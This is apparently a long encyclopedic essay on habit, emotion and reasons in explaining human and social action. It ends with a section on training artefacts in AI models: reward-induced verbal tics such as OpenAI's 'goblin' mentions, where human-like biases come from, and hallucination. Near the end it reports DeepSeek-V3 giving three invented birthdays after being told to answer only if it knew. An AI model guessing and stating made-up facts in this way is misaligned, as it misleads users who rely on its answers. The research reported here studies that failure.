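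Molinero and colleagues tried contingency degradation, a test that leaves the reward valuable but makes the response a bad way to get it. In training, pressing a key during any given second earned coins 60 per cent of the time, and not pressing earned nothing. In the test, pressing still earned coins 60 per cent of the time, but not pressing earned them 90 per cent of the time. Pressing therefore went from raising the chance of coins by 60 percentage points to lowering it by 30, so anyone who wanted coins should have stopped pressing.

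In three experiments, with 50, 57 and 147 students, Molinero and colleagues had students practise one response about four times as much as another over three days. They found no good evidence that the extra practice made students more likely to keep pressing when it cost them coins. Many students did keep pressing, but they tended to be those who still believed that pressing produced coins. In the second experiment, students pressed in about 62 per cent of the available seconds during the test, compared with under 41 per cent in the other two. They were also the least aware that pressing now cost them coins. On a scale from −100 (pressing prevented the reward) to 100 (pressing produced it), their average rating was about −5, compared with about −27 in the other experiments. Much of this persistence probably has a rational explanation, in which students acted on a false belief.

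Three days in a laboratory may be too little time to form a habit. Ceceli, Myers and Tricomi (2020), in *Demonstrating and disrupting well-learned habits*, used associations that people have had since childhood. They asked students to press a key for one colour of traffic light and hold back for another. Students did better when green meant press and red meant hold back than when the colours were reversed, while those who saw blue and purple lights did equally well either way. In later experiments, telling students how well they were doing did not remove the red-green difference, but combining this feedback with an offer of money did.

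The money seems to have made the students work harder at overriding a habit. Bryan Caplan would say that if an incentive changes how someone behaves, she could have behaved the new way all along and preferred not to. That is implausible here, because the students were trying to follow the instructions from the start and nobody prefers to press the wrong key.

### Whether a habitual act is rational

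In *Habits in action*, Pollard (2002) argues that a habit can explain what someone does without justifying it. Having bitten your nails for years is not a reason to bite them today. A person acting from habit also doesn't usually have her past behaviour in mind, so it can't be what persuades her.

Perhaps a woman who brushes her teeth on autopilot does so for a reason, such as the time of day, being in the bathroom or a craving for peppermint. If someone later asks her why she did it, she can give a sensible answer, but it may be hard to tell whether she is remembering a reason or making one up. Pollard concludes that habitual acts are not done for reasons.

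Many philosophers hold that an act is rational only if the person does it for a reason. Since people act from habit for much of the day, it would follow that they seldom act rationally, which is an odd thing to say of rational agents. Pollard therefore rejects this view and thinks a habitual act can be rational even though the person doesn't do it for a reason.

Others see habit and reasons as less separate. Hornett (2021), in *Familiar Paths*, denies that habits are mindless dispositions and argues that they affect the reasons for which people act. This fits some habits better than others. A commuter on autopilot will usually take another road if he sees that his own is closed, so his route still depends to some extent on whether it gets him to work. The popcorn eaters seem to have kept eating after the taste had stopped giving them a reason to. Owens (2017), in *Habitual agency*, treats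 habit as an exception to the idea that acting freely means acting on one's view of what would be best. If he is right, someone who acts from habit is still acting, and we needn't treat her behaviour as a reflex.

Whichever view is correct, we can judge the habit instead of the act, as with the Saturday driver's routine. Ceceli and colleagues point out that looking both ways before crossing the road is best done automatically, even when no cars are coming. Looking achieves nothing on an empty road, but it would be silly to call it irrational, because the habit is worth having and you would have to look anyway to find out whether the road was empty.

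A sensible habit can also produce a bad result. Pollard's example is an English driver who leaves the ferry at Calais and continues to drive on the left. Pollard holds him responsible because people can override a habit, unlike a knee reflex. But, like the Saturday driver, he may only have failed to carry out an intention he still has, which is careless but not irrational. If he knew he was likely to forget and decided not to bother with a reminder, that decision may have been irrational. If he notices he is on the left and stays there, habit alone no longer explains his behaviour.

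Someone who eats stale popcorn without thinking may not be going against her own judgement, since she may never have considered whether to stop. If she eats it while thinking that she should not, she is irrational, even if habit helps explain why she does it. Other habits, such as twiddling one's hair, neither serve nor hinder an aim, so there is little point in calling them rational or irrational.

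### Kicking the door

People also do things for no further purpose when they are upset or overjoyed. The philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse called many of these acts arational. Scarantino and Nielsen (2015), in *Voodoo dolls and angry lions*, list some of her examples, which include kicking a door out of anger, gouging holes in a photograph out of hatred, and rolling around in one's dead wife's clothes out of grief. Hursthouse gave three conditions for an arational act:

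1. The person does it intentionally.
2. She does not do it for a reason, because she doesn't believe that it is a means to anything she values.
3. She would not have done it without the emotion.

Unlike a habit, an arational act need not be automatic, and the person may never have done anything like it before. For example, a widower can lie down among his wife's clothes once, deliberately, without believing it will achieve anything.

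Michael Smith replied that the widower does have a relevant desire and belief. He wants to roll around in the clothes, and he believes that he can do so by doing what he is doing. Smith admitted that this is not very illuminating unless we add that the man is grieving. The reply also makes reasons too easy to find, since we could say the same of anyone who acts intentionally.

Peter Goldie tried to say more about where such desires come from. In one example, Jane hates Joan and would like to scratch out her eyes, but civilised restraint stops her. She imagines doing it, and scratches out the eyes in Joan's photograph instead. This account explains the attack on the photograph but not the one on the door, which doesn't stand for anyone. Goldie accepted that in cases like the door, the emotion may be the whole explanation.

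Scarantino and Nielsen think Hursthouse's examples are of two kinds. Some acts serve the emotion's goal, while others redirect it, much as an animal may do something apparently irrelevant when it can't do what it is motivated to do. On this view, to explain why a man kicked a door, we need to know what his anger motivated him to do and what prevented him from doing it.

Hursthouse's word is useful because it stops us from inventing a purpose for the widower and then criticising him for pursuing it badly. But an act that fits her description can still be irrational. If a man with a broken toe judges that he should leave the door alone but kicks it anyway, he acts against his own judgement, so the kick is irrational even though his anger explains it.

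We can sometimes check whether an act had a purpose. If a man is kicking a door because it is stuck, he should stop once it opens. If he keeps kicking it after that, he is probably angry. Habit is a better explanation if he is in a good mood and kicks the door every morning because it used to stick.

### When to prefer habit as the explanation

People's accounts of why they do things are unreliable. Before the popcorn studies, the researchers asked 22 people why they ate popcorn at the cinema, and 17 said it tasted good. Yet taste made little difference to how much the regular eaters ate there. Feeling that an action is automatic does not prove that it is a habit either. In one of de Wit's experiments, people with three days' training agreed more strongly than people with one day's training that they had pressed without having to remember to, but both groups adjusted equally well when the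 snack lost its value.

Better evidence comes from changing the result and the cue separately. Suppose a woman always buys a biscuit with her morning coffee. We would first need to know that she has often done this in the same café, and that she no longer wants the biscuit. We can't assume she doesn't want it just because most people would be sick of biscuits by now, since she may be saving them for her children. If she keeps buying biscuits she doesn't want, but stops when the café moves its till, habit is a good explanation. If she also buys them in cafés she has never visited, she probably has some other reason.

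Persisting is stronger evidence for a habit than stopping is against one, because people can override habits when they have time to think. We could therefore see what the woman orders when a long queue behind her leaves her little time to think. Repetition alone doesn't rule out a reason, so researchers need similar care when they extend the idea of habit to organisational routines, to what Max Weber called traditional action, or to the verbal tics of language models.

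The neighbour knows of only one journey by the Saturday driver, but the route can help explain it. If the man took his usual turning at his usual junction while daydreaming, habit explains it well. But if roadworks had closed that road and he found his way to the office through streets he had never driven before, no familiar junction could have triggered those turns, so he was probably trying to get there.

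## Reasons and causes in explaining social action

A neighbour who wants to understand the Saturday driver can look for a reason first and turn to habit if she doesn't find one. Many historians, economists and sociologists work in the same order when they study wars, elections and market panics. They ask what beliefs and aims would have made an act sensible, then use emotion, custom or error to explain whatever those beliefs and aims can't.

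This order may just be convenient. Some philosophers make the stronger claim that a rational act needs no explanation beyond the reasons for it, whereas an irrational act does, but that is much harder to defend.

### Weber's yardstick

The sociologist Max Weber started from rational action for convenience. Weber (1947), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, a translation of work that first appeared in German in 1922, distinguished four types of action:

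1. Instrumentally rational action, in which someone weighs ends, means and side effects against one another.
2. Value-rational action, which someone performs for its own sake, whatever it costs, because duty, honour or religion demands it.
3. Affectual action, which comes from emotion.
4. Traditional action, which comes from long practice.

Someone watching a man chop wood can't tell which type of action she is seeing. Weber points out that he may be earning a wage, stocking up on fuel, enjoying himself or working off a rage. He may also chop wood every October because he always has. One act can also belong to several types. Jon Elster, in a chapter of Turner's *The Cambridge Companion to Weber* (2000), discusses societies with blood feuds, where a man may regard revenge as an unconditional duty and use great ingenuity to track down whoever insulted his sister.

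Weber thought that impulse or habit governs most of what people do. He still recommended working out the fully rational course of action first, because it is unambiguous, and then treating other influences as causes of deviation from it. To explain the war of 1866 between Prussia and Austria, for example, a historian should ask how the commanders Moltke and Benedek would each have acted with full knowledge of his own situation and his opponent's. The historian can then attribute any departure from that course to misinformation, strategic mistakes, bad logic, temperament or aims unrelated to strategy.

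This comparison does not show whether Benedek was irrational. No commander knows everything about both armies, and one who acts sensibly on a false report will depart from Weber's standard without making any error in reasoning.

Weber's other example, a panic on the stock exchange, raises a different difficulty. Suppose bad news reduces a share's value from £100 to £90, but the price falls to £60. Some of the selling behind the last £30 of the fall may be rational. An investor who sees others selling in fright may calmly sell at £80 because she expects to buy the share back at £60. Her sale has a rational explanation, even though she wouldn't have sold if nobody had been afraid.

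Elster adds that people can match the rational course by accident. Smokers and non-smokers both tend to exaggerate the dangers of smoking, but smokers also play them down to reassure themselves. Their errors partly cancel out, so their beliefs are more accurate than those of non-smokers without being any more rational. Elster also borrows Davidson's example of a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that he loses his hold. His desire helped to cause the very thing that would satisfy it, but he did not let go for that reason. An observer who investigates only deviations from the rational course would overlook both cases.

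These objections limit what we can learn from the yardstick but don't make it useless. Lee (2010), in *Reclaiming Davidson's Methodological Rationalism as Galilean Idealization in Psychology*, compares it to a frictionless plane. A physicist can start with such a plane without believing one exists, and add friction later.

Sometimes we cannot measure what people want without some such assumption. Before Davidson developed his views on charity, he and Patrick Suppes studied betting. If a woman accepts a bet, we can't tell from this alone how likely she thinks she is to win or how much she wants the prize. They therefore looked for a case where someone would be equally happy with either of two bets. Suppose one bet pays $11 if some event happens and nothing if it doesn't, and the other pays nothing if it happens and $11 if it doesn't. If p is the probability she gives the event, u is the value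 she puts on each sum, and she maximises expected value, then

p × u($11) + (1 − p) × u($0) = p × u($0) + (1 − p) × u($11),

which simplifies to

(2p − 1) × (u($11) − u($0)) = 0.

She would rather have $11 than nothing, so p must be a half. Once researchers know this, they can use bets on the same event to measure how much she values other prizes.

The model's predictions failed. According to Lee, this led Davidson to give up experimental psychology and develop his argument for charity, which turned an assumption that experiments could refute into a condition for having beliefs. Weber's yardstick does not require treating the assumption as such a condition.

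### Having a reason and acting on it

Weber thought that explaining an act takes both a reason that makes sense of it and evidence that people actually behave that way. Without the evidence, he considered an interpretation only a plausible hypothesis, however much sense it made. For example, if two coins have the same face value but one contains more silver, people have a reason to spend the poorer coin and keep the better one. The better coins disappear from circulation, which is how we know that people do this.

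Philosophers later disagreed about whether explaining an act by reasons requires a generalisation of this kind. Carl Hempel, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, held that explaining an event means showing that it was to be expected, given the circumstances and some general laws. His example is John Dewey's observation, while washing up, that soap bubbles grew from under the rims of hot glasses he had placed upside down on a plate, then shrank back. The glasses had trapped cool air, which expanded as it warmed and contracted as the glasses cooled. The laws governing gases connect these facts to the bubbles' movement.

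The philosopher William Dray argued in 1957 that historians explain individual actions differently, by showing that an action was the thing to do given what the person believed and wanted. One of his examples is Louis XIV, who in 1688 stopped threatening the Dutch with his army, which left William of Orange free to invade England. Louis expected the invasion to start a long civil war that would keep the English and the Dutch busy while he fought in Germany.

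*Dray on Rational Explanation* (1966) sets out Dray's and Hempel's forms of explanation. In Dray's version, Louis was in a certain kind of situation, the thing to do in such a situation is to withdraw, and so he withdrew. Hempel's version replaces the middle step with two premises, that Louis was a rational agent at the time and that any rational agent in such a situation will probably withdraw.

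Hempel objected that Dray's middle step expresses a norm, an objection he restated in *Dispositional Explanation and the Covering-Law Model* (1976). The step shows what was appropriate, but not why Louis did it. To explain that, we also need to know that he was disposed to do what was appropriate. He might have had an excellent strategic reason to move his troops, but moved them because he had quarrelled with a general.

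This objection seems right. Historians usually take for granted that a ruler acted on the considerations they describe, but this is an assumption about causes, which his letters might confirm or refute. Hempel's own version is too demanding, though. Several courses of action may have been reasonable for Louis, and nobody knows a law that would have predicted which one a rational king would choose. *Who's Afraid of the Big Bad Wolf?* argues that we can make better sense of Dray if we stop assuming that every use of a generalisation commits historians to Hempel's model. It might be enough to know that Louis generally acted on calculations of this sort, which is a generalisation about one man.

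Martin Hollis took a position closer to Dray's, writing in 1977 that "rational action is its own explanation". His chapter *Understanding social action* describes how we might apply Weber's method to a general who orders a regiment to advance. We first work out whether this was his best decision. If it was, this reconstruction shows how he reached it. If it wasn't, his failure to act rationally is "what needs further explanation".

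Whether the general's reasons leave anything to explain depends on our question. They may explain why he advanced instead of retreating, but they will not explain why he saw an opportunity that three other generals in the same position missed. That may have to do with his training or how well he had slept. And if our reconstruction relies on an advantage he never noticed, he made the best decision, but not for the reason we gave.

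Reasons can also explain an act without making it look sensible. Grüne-Yanoff (2008), in *Action Explanations Are Not Inherently Normative*, gives an example from southern Germany in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. The share of mothers who never breastfed differed by up to 30 per cent between neighbouring regions, and more babies died where fewer mothers breastfed. Grüne-Yanoff argues that mothers copied those around them. A mother believed that other women did not breastfeed, so she intended not to either. This explains her behaviour by her state of mind but does not present it as what she should have done.

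Some women had better reasons to conform. One who moved to Bavaria from northern Germany was condemned and threatened for breastfeeding her children. Grüne-Yanoff thinks such pressure was too rare to explain the pattern, and that mothers could have noticed how many more babies died in some villages than in others. But copying experienced neighbours is usually a reasonable way to learn to look after a baby, and a young mother might not have been able to tell what was causing the deaths. To decide whether the mothers were irrational, we would need to know what they could have found out, but we don't need to decide this to accept that they were imitating one another.

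### Rational and irrational beliefs

The dispute about actions has a parallel in the study of science. In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), the philosopher Larry Laudan argued that sociologists should explain a scientist's belief only when its rational merits fail to explain it. If a chemist accepts a theory because it solves more problems than its rivals, a historian of ideas can explain this by describing those problems. If he accepts a worse theory, a sociologist may look for an explanation in his politics or career.

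David Bloor had rejected this division of labour a year earlier in *Knowledge and Social Imagery*. His symmetry rule requires sociologists to explain true and false beliefs, and rational and irrational ones, by the same kinds of cause. If social interests can help to explain why some chemists kept believing a bad theory, they may also help to explain why others accepted a good one.

Whether a belief is true is a poor guide to how someone came to hold it. The experts who called basketball's hot hand an illusion were mistaken but had a respectable argument, while some fans may have believed in the hot hand only because they see streaks everywhere. Laudan can accept this because his rule depends on whether a belief is rational, not whether it is true.

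A problem for his rule is that a good argument does not persuade anyone by itself. The bias in the hot-hand calculation is visible in three coin flips, yet experts took decades to notice it. Whether they noticed depended on what they had learned to check and whose work they trusted, and sociologists can study both. A student may also accept a well-supported theory merely to please her professor. In that case the theory's merits do not explain her belief, just as a good strategic reason for a king's decision does not explain it if he acted out of pique.

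Laudan could reply that training only enables people to recognise a good argument, and that the argument explains why they accept one conclusion rather than its opposite. That seems fair for someone who has followed the argument. But we have to find out whether she has, and we can't do that just by judging her belief rational by our standards.

Bloor's rule has the opposite weakness. Suppose two statisticians accept the correction to the hot-hand calculation. Anna has checked every row of the table of coin flips, while Ben agrees because his head of department does. They may have the same training, ambitions and colleagues, but if the table had contained an error, Anna would probably have rejected the correction and Ben would not have. An explanation that leaves out her checking misses this difference.

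Bloor did not claim that all causes of belief are social, so he could count Anna's checking as a cause and add that she learned to check proofs from other people. But if checking a proof and deferring to a boss are the same kind of cause, the rule excludes very little. If they are different kinds, some rational beliefs do have a kind of cause that irrational ones lack.

A more familiar charge is that views like Bloor's refute themselves. As Tena-Sánchez (2014) puts it in *Raymond Boudon*, if someone tells us that every claim is merely an exercise of power and so has no validity, we can ask why we should accept his own claim. This objection works against anyone who thinks that a social cause makes a belief invalid. Bloor did not think so, and he wanted sociologists to apply his rule to their own beliefs too.

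The hot hand is also a reason to begin an inquiry Bloor's way. In 1990, a sociologist who followed Laudan would have explained the experts' belief by its merits and looked for a psychological cause of the fans' belief. She would have missed the possibility that some fans were responding to real streaks, and would have had no reason to ask why experts found a flawed calculation so convincing. A sociologist who asked how both groups had formed their beliefs could have described what each had observed and checked, and later changed her verdict without starting again.

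### Where rational choice fails

So far, the question has been whether a person had a good reason and acted on it. Elster divides this into more specific conditions:

1. The act is the best way to satisfy the person's desires, given her beliefs.
2. Her beliefs are well grounded in the information she has.
3. She has put a sensible amount of time, effort and money into gathering information, given what she expects it to cost and to be worth.

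The desires and beliefs must also cause the act in the right way, unlike those of the climber who lost his grip.

The conditions concern the person's own point of view, so a rational act can turn out badly. They also require more than that the act fit the person's beliefs. Someone who wants to kill an enemy, and thinks sticking a pin in a doll is the best way to do it, meets the first condition when he sticks in the pin, but his belief about the doll fails the second.

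The first condition fails when someone acts against her own judgement, or when anger or a craving cuts short her thinking about ends and means. The second can fail through confusion, such as a mistake in statistics, or through wishful thinking. Elster allows a person's desires to affect how hard she looks for evidence, because it is worth looking harder when more is at stake, but not what she concludes from it.

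We can sometimes distinguish wishful thinking from confusion by looking at many errors together. Elster mentions a salesman whose mistakes in addition tend to favour him, though he does not make them on purpose. If he were just careless, about half his mistakes should favour the customer, and the chance that at least 18 out of 20 would favour the salesman would be about 1 in 5,000. Such a pattern would suggest a motive, but he might be cheating, in which case his arithmetic is fine and his false totals have a rational explanation. We could ask him to add up similar bills when he has nothing to gain or lose, but a cheat and a wishful thinker might both give more accurate totals. It would be better evidence of wishful thinking if he also relied on the false totals in his private accounts, where they could only mislead him.

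People can fail the third condition by gathering too little information or too much. A driver who is in a hurry to cross an unfamiliar city may be foolish not to buy a map. If a doctor orders too many tests, the patient may die before the doctor chooses a treatment.

A rational-choice explanation can also be incomplete when nobody has been irrational. If two routes through the city are equally good, the driver's beliefs and desires explain why he took one of them but not why he took the left-hand one. He may also have no way of knowing how much effort to put into finding the best route, since he can't tell what more information is worth until he has it. Habit, custom or chance must then complete the explanation. A social scientist who looks for such causes only after finding a fault in someone's reasoning would miss them here.

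### Boudon's good reasons

The French sociologist Raymond Boudon wanted to keep explaining actions by people's reasons, but thought that economists recognised too few kinds of reason. Voting is his best-known example. Suppose a woman values her party's victory at £5,000, and her vote has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the election. The expected benefit of voting is half a penny. If voting takes an hour that she values at £10, she should stay at home, yet millions of people vote.

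Boudon's solution, as Tena-Sánchez describes it, is that people vote because they believe that democracy is valuable, that they ought to help preserve it, and that one party would govern better than the others. Boudon assumed that people generally have good reasons, in the circumstances as they understand them, for what they do and believe. These reasons may concern facts or values as well as the means to an end. He thought that saying society has "socialised" people to vote explains nothing, because it only names a process that nobody has described.

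Boudon thought that some social outcomes are not brought about for a reason. In 1973 he explained inequality in education by the decisions of individuals with different starting points. Each decision may be sensible for the person making it, but together they reproduce inequalities that nobody intended.

The voting puzzle partly depends on assuming that the woman cares only about herself, which rational choice theory does not require. If her party's victory would be worth £100 to each of 50 million people, the total expected benefit of her vote is £5,000. Even if she values other people's gains at only a hundredth of her own, this is worth £50 to her, and she should vote. Boudon's reasons may still describe her thinking better than this calculation, but her voting doesn't show that we need them.

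The other difficulty is that someone can share all three of the beliefs Boudon mentions and still stay at home, so his explanation needs something more, as Dray's did. Karl-Dieter Opp objects that Boudon gives no rule for deciding which of a person's many reasons actually caused the behaviour, and argues that a broad version of rational-choice theory could include the reasons Boudon lists. Gianluca Manzo thinks that admitting so many kinds of reason deprives the theory of its power to predict. He suggests looking for what activates particular reasons, such as a person's social identity, emotions or rules of thumb.

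Manzo's suggestion would make Boudon's account easier to test. If a sense of civic duty brings people to the polls, reminding some of them of that duty shortly before an election should raise turnout among them. If the reminder makes no difference, voters may only be citing duty to justify themselves afterwards. Pierre Demeulenaere raises the more basic objection that Boudon needs a general account of what makes a reason good. Without one, an observer can find good reasons for anything, as the most generous interpreters of the Azande could.

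### The missiles in Cuba

In 1962, the Soviet Union secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba. On 14 October an American U-2 spy plane photographed launch sites under construction, and on 22 October President Kennedy announced the discovery and a naval blockade. Six days later, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles.

The political scientist Graham Allison used the crisis to compare ways of explaining what governments do, first in an article of 1969 and then in his book *Essence of Decision* (1971). One way is to treat the government as a single person with a plan. On this approach, we can ask what the Soviet Union hoped to gain. It might have wanted to defend Cuba from invasion, to obtain something to bargain with, or to narrow the large American lead in long-range nuclear missiles. Allison thought that the American lead explained the decision to send missiles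 fairly well. But it did not explain how the Soviet forces installed them:

| What the Soviet forces did | Why it is odd as part of one plan | Allison's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| They shipped the missiles in great secrecy but built the launch sites in the open. | The secret had to last until the missiles were ready. | Different organisations handled the shipping and the building. The building crews had worked only in the Soviet Union, where they did not hide their sites. |
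| They laid out the sites in the same pattern as at home. | American analysts knew the pattern from earlier photographs. | The crews followed their standard procedure. |
| They did not have anti-aircraft missiles ready to protect the sites before building them. | Those missiles might have kept spy planes away. | The air-defence forces and the rocket forces each kept to their own timetable. |

The missiles were hidden on the way, but the crews took little trouble to conceal the sites, and it is hard to explain both as parts of a single plan. If Khrushchev wanted the Americans to find the missiles, he had no reason to hide them on the way. Perhaps he expected to finish before a spy plane came, but that would not explain why the crews did so little to conceal the sites, since camouflage would have been an easy precaution.

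Allison proposed instead that a large organisation mostly does what it already has procedures for. Soviet leaders could decide to send missiles to Cuba, but they depended on thousands of people to install them, and those people did it the way they knew. Leaving a site uncovered may have been sensible in the Soviet Union, where the army controlled the surrounding land, but it was a mistake within range of American planes. The crews began to camouflage the sites after Kennedy's announcement, so they evidently could have done so earlier. This fits Allison's account, because organisations, like people with habits, can depart from a routine when something draws attention to it.

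A routine can explain why the Soviet missiles were exposed without reference to any reason the Soviet Union had for exposing them. But the routine consists of what individual people do, and they may each have had good reasons. An engineer who follows the manual finishes on time and avoids trouble with his superiors. Weber insisted that, for a sociologist, no collective personality "acts", and that words like "state" refer to the actions of individuals. If he was right, the exposed sites are puzzling only if we treat the aims of Khrushchev, the shippers and the engineers as those of one mind. Allison also described a third approach, which treats a government's behaviour as the result of bargaining between officials with different interests.

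Stephen Krasner argued in 1972 that Allison's approach lets leaders escape responsibility, even though they choose their senior officials and can overrule procedures on matters they care about. Jonathan Bendor and Thomas Hammond objected in *Rethinking Allison's Models* (1992) that the rational explanation he tested was too crude because it took too little account of how each government would act on its expectations of the other. Its failure is therefore little guide to what a better rational explanation could achieve. They also argued that simple routines need not make an organisation's behaviour rigid, since a few simple rules can produce quite complicated behaviour, and that routines allow organisations to do things their members could not manage otherwise.

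Allison had to infer the Soviet routines largely from American evidence. Soviet sources that became available later suggest another explanation for the exposed sites. Before the operation, a delegation under Marshal Sergei Biryuzov, the head of the rocket forces, visited Cuba and reported that palm trees would hide the missiles. In *Blundering on the Brink* (2023), Sergey Radchenko and Vladislav Zubok use Soviet military records to show that the officers who had to install the missiles found the palms much too sparse.

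If Khrushchev believed the report, he had a reason for approving a plan without better camouflage, and we can apply Elster's conditions to him. His decision fitted his belief, and he had some grounds for that belief, since the report came from the commander responsible for the missiles. The main fault was how little anyone did to check it. Because so much depended on secrecy, it would have been worth sending someone to look at the palms from the air.

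This does not make Allison's explanation redundant. Khrushchev's false belief may explain why he did not demand more camouflage, but it does not explain why the crews used the standard layout or left equipment in the open once they could see how thin the trees were. The crews' orders would help to settle whether routine explains this. If their commanders told them to conceal the sites and the crews still built them in the usual way, routine is a good explanation. If the commanders told them to rely on the palms, the crews were carrying out a mistaken plan.

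## Training artefacts in AI behaviour

A training artefact is an unintended feature of an AI system's behaviour that comes from an accident of its data or rewards. A language model can pick up a routine that nobody wrote, whereas the crews who built the missile sites in Cuba were following procedures that someone had written for a purpose.

Developers usually begin by pretraining a network to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of text. They then fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as instructions paired with good answers. Many also use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring system gives each one a number called a reward, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The reward doesn't show which feature of an answer raised its score, so any feature that high-scoring answers happen to share can become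 more common.

### The goblins

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the investigation that followed. A safety researcher had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few of the model's answers and asked colleagues to check for those too. They found that since the launch, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent and its use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent.

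A word can become more common for good reasons. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurring expression that has little to do with what the conversation needs. OpenAI eventually identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics in its models, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

Goblins became more common still with GPT-5.4, and this time there was a clue to the cause. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and the "Nerdy" one used a system prompt (text that a developer places before the user's message) telling the model to be a playful mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins. Its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT.

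This is only a correlation. A request for playful language might by itself lead the model to mention goblins, and people who want a nerdy chatbot may ask more questions about fantasy games. OpenAI therefore compared answers that the model had given to the same task during training, some with creature words and some without. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the creature answers higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets. Perhaps those answers were also more playful in other ways and scored higher for that reason. Training would still have made the model mention goblins more often, as long as they kept appearing in high-scoring answers.

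The reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, yet a third of the mentions of goblins appeared without it. During training, mentions of goblins and gremlins increased by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. OpenAI thinks its reuse of the model's outputs helped the habit spread. Developers fine-tune models partly on text that earlier models wrote, so a tic rewarded in one setting can end up among the training examples for every setting. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data.

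None of this evidence comes from an experiment on the reward. The cleanest test would be to train the same model twice, once with the reward and once without, and compare how often each version mentions goblins. OpenAI does not report doing this. It did retire the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4's answers. Retiring it changed the prompt, so the drop shows that the prompt brought goblins out, but not how the model acquired the tendency.

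OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 had, although OpenAI never offered it with the Nerdy personality, so the Nerdy prompt alone cannot have been responsible. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the instruction forbids mentioning goblins, pigeons and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query".

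OpenAI's post gives no figure for any model trained after the change. Even if such a model never mentioned goblins, we could not tell whether removing the reward or filtering the data was responsible. Wu and colleagues reviewed the evidence up to 1 October 2026 and found few comparable measurements of verbal habits in the newest models from any developer. They list GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol as OpenAI's current models.

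Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, ran controlled experiments on much smaller models. They fine-tuned models to mention goblins under one system prompt, then counted how often they did so under others. Llama-3.1-8B, trained under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", mentioned goblins in 60 per cent of its answers under that prompt and 51 per cent under other prompts. But a model trained under a prompt called Playful Mentor mentioned goblins mostly under that prompt, with a gap of 62 percentage points between it and the others. Zhao and colleagues' explanation is that behaviour learned under a prompt tends to spread less to other prompts the further that prompt is from the model's default character.

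If large models work the same way, rewarding goblins under the Nerdy prompt would not be enough to spread them everywhere, and the reuse of outputs would matter more. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues first taught a model to mention goblins with no system prompt, then again under a particular prompt. The average gap fell from 63.5 points to 4.8. Reused outputs could have a similar effect if they put goblins into ordinary examples. The comparison is loose, though, because Zhao and colleagues trained on examples, whereas OpenAI's goblins began with a reward.

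Mentioning a goblin in an answer about tax returns is hard to call irrational, since it breaks no rule of logic, probability or choice. The reward given in training explains why the model tends to do this, but the model receives no reward during the conversation. The explanation is therefore non-rational, like explaining a starling's preference by how its ancestors hunted.

### Where human-like biases come from

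Researchers have also found that language models share many human biases, whose causes are harder to trace than those of the goblins. A model might have absorbed these biases from human writing during pretraining, learned them from fine-tuning examples or acquired them by chance. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tried to separate these causes by swapping the fine-tuning data of two models.

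The tests covered 32 biases. In the test for anchoring, the model answers a neutral question about what percentage it would allocate to some purpose. In another version, it must first say whether it intends to allocate more than 74 per cent. The bias score runs from −1 to 1 and is positive if the extra question moves the answers in the direction expected of people.

The two pretrained models were OLMo-7B and T5-11B, which other researchers had already fine-tuned on different datasets. Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned each model on each dataset, using three random seeds to vary such things as the order of the examples. If the biases came mainly from the fine-tuning data, models that shared a dataset should have had similar scores. If they came mainly from pretraining, models built on the same pretrained model should have had similar scores.

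The results fit the second prediction better. On a standard measure of how well groups hold together, which runs from −1 to 1, grouping the models by pretraining scored 0.104, grouping them by fine-tuning data scored 0.028, and random groups scored 0.014. Even the pretraining groups were rather loose, but the researchers found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned. Changing the random seed considerably altered the size of some biases, though averaging over seeds gave more stable results.

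It would be easy to conclude that the biases were already there after pretraining and that fine-tuning did little. The scores for three of them, before and after each model's original fine-tuning, suggest otherwise:

| Bias | OLMo before | OLMo after | T5 before | T5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overvaluing certain outcomes | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Judging valid arguments by whether the conclusion is believable | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
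| Judging invalid arguments in the same way | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

Most of these biases hardly showed until fine-tuning. Itzhak and colleagues suggest that pretraining leaves a latent tendency that fine-tuning brings out. Swapping the fine-tuning datasets supports this, because on the first two biases most OLMo models stayed negative and most T5 models stayed positive whichever dataset they received. So pretraining largely explains why the two models' biases differ, but the biases would have been much weaker without fine-tuning.

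The experiment also groups several differences under "pretraining". OLMo and T5 differ in size, architecture and the text they learned from, and the results don't show which difference mattered. The experiment also left out reinforcement learning, which produced the goblins and might reshape biases more than fine-tuning on examples does.

### When guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

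Part of the explanation lies in pretraining. A model can learn to spell from regularities in its text, but no regularity links a name to a birthday. Kalai and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Any language model can double as a judge of statements, if we treat it as accepting those to which it gives a high enough probability. Suppose we test this judge on a mixture of half valid statements and half errors. Then, roughly,

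rate of errors when the model writes ≥ 2 × rate of errors when it judges.

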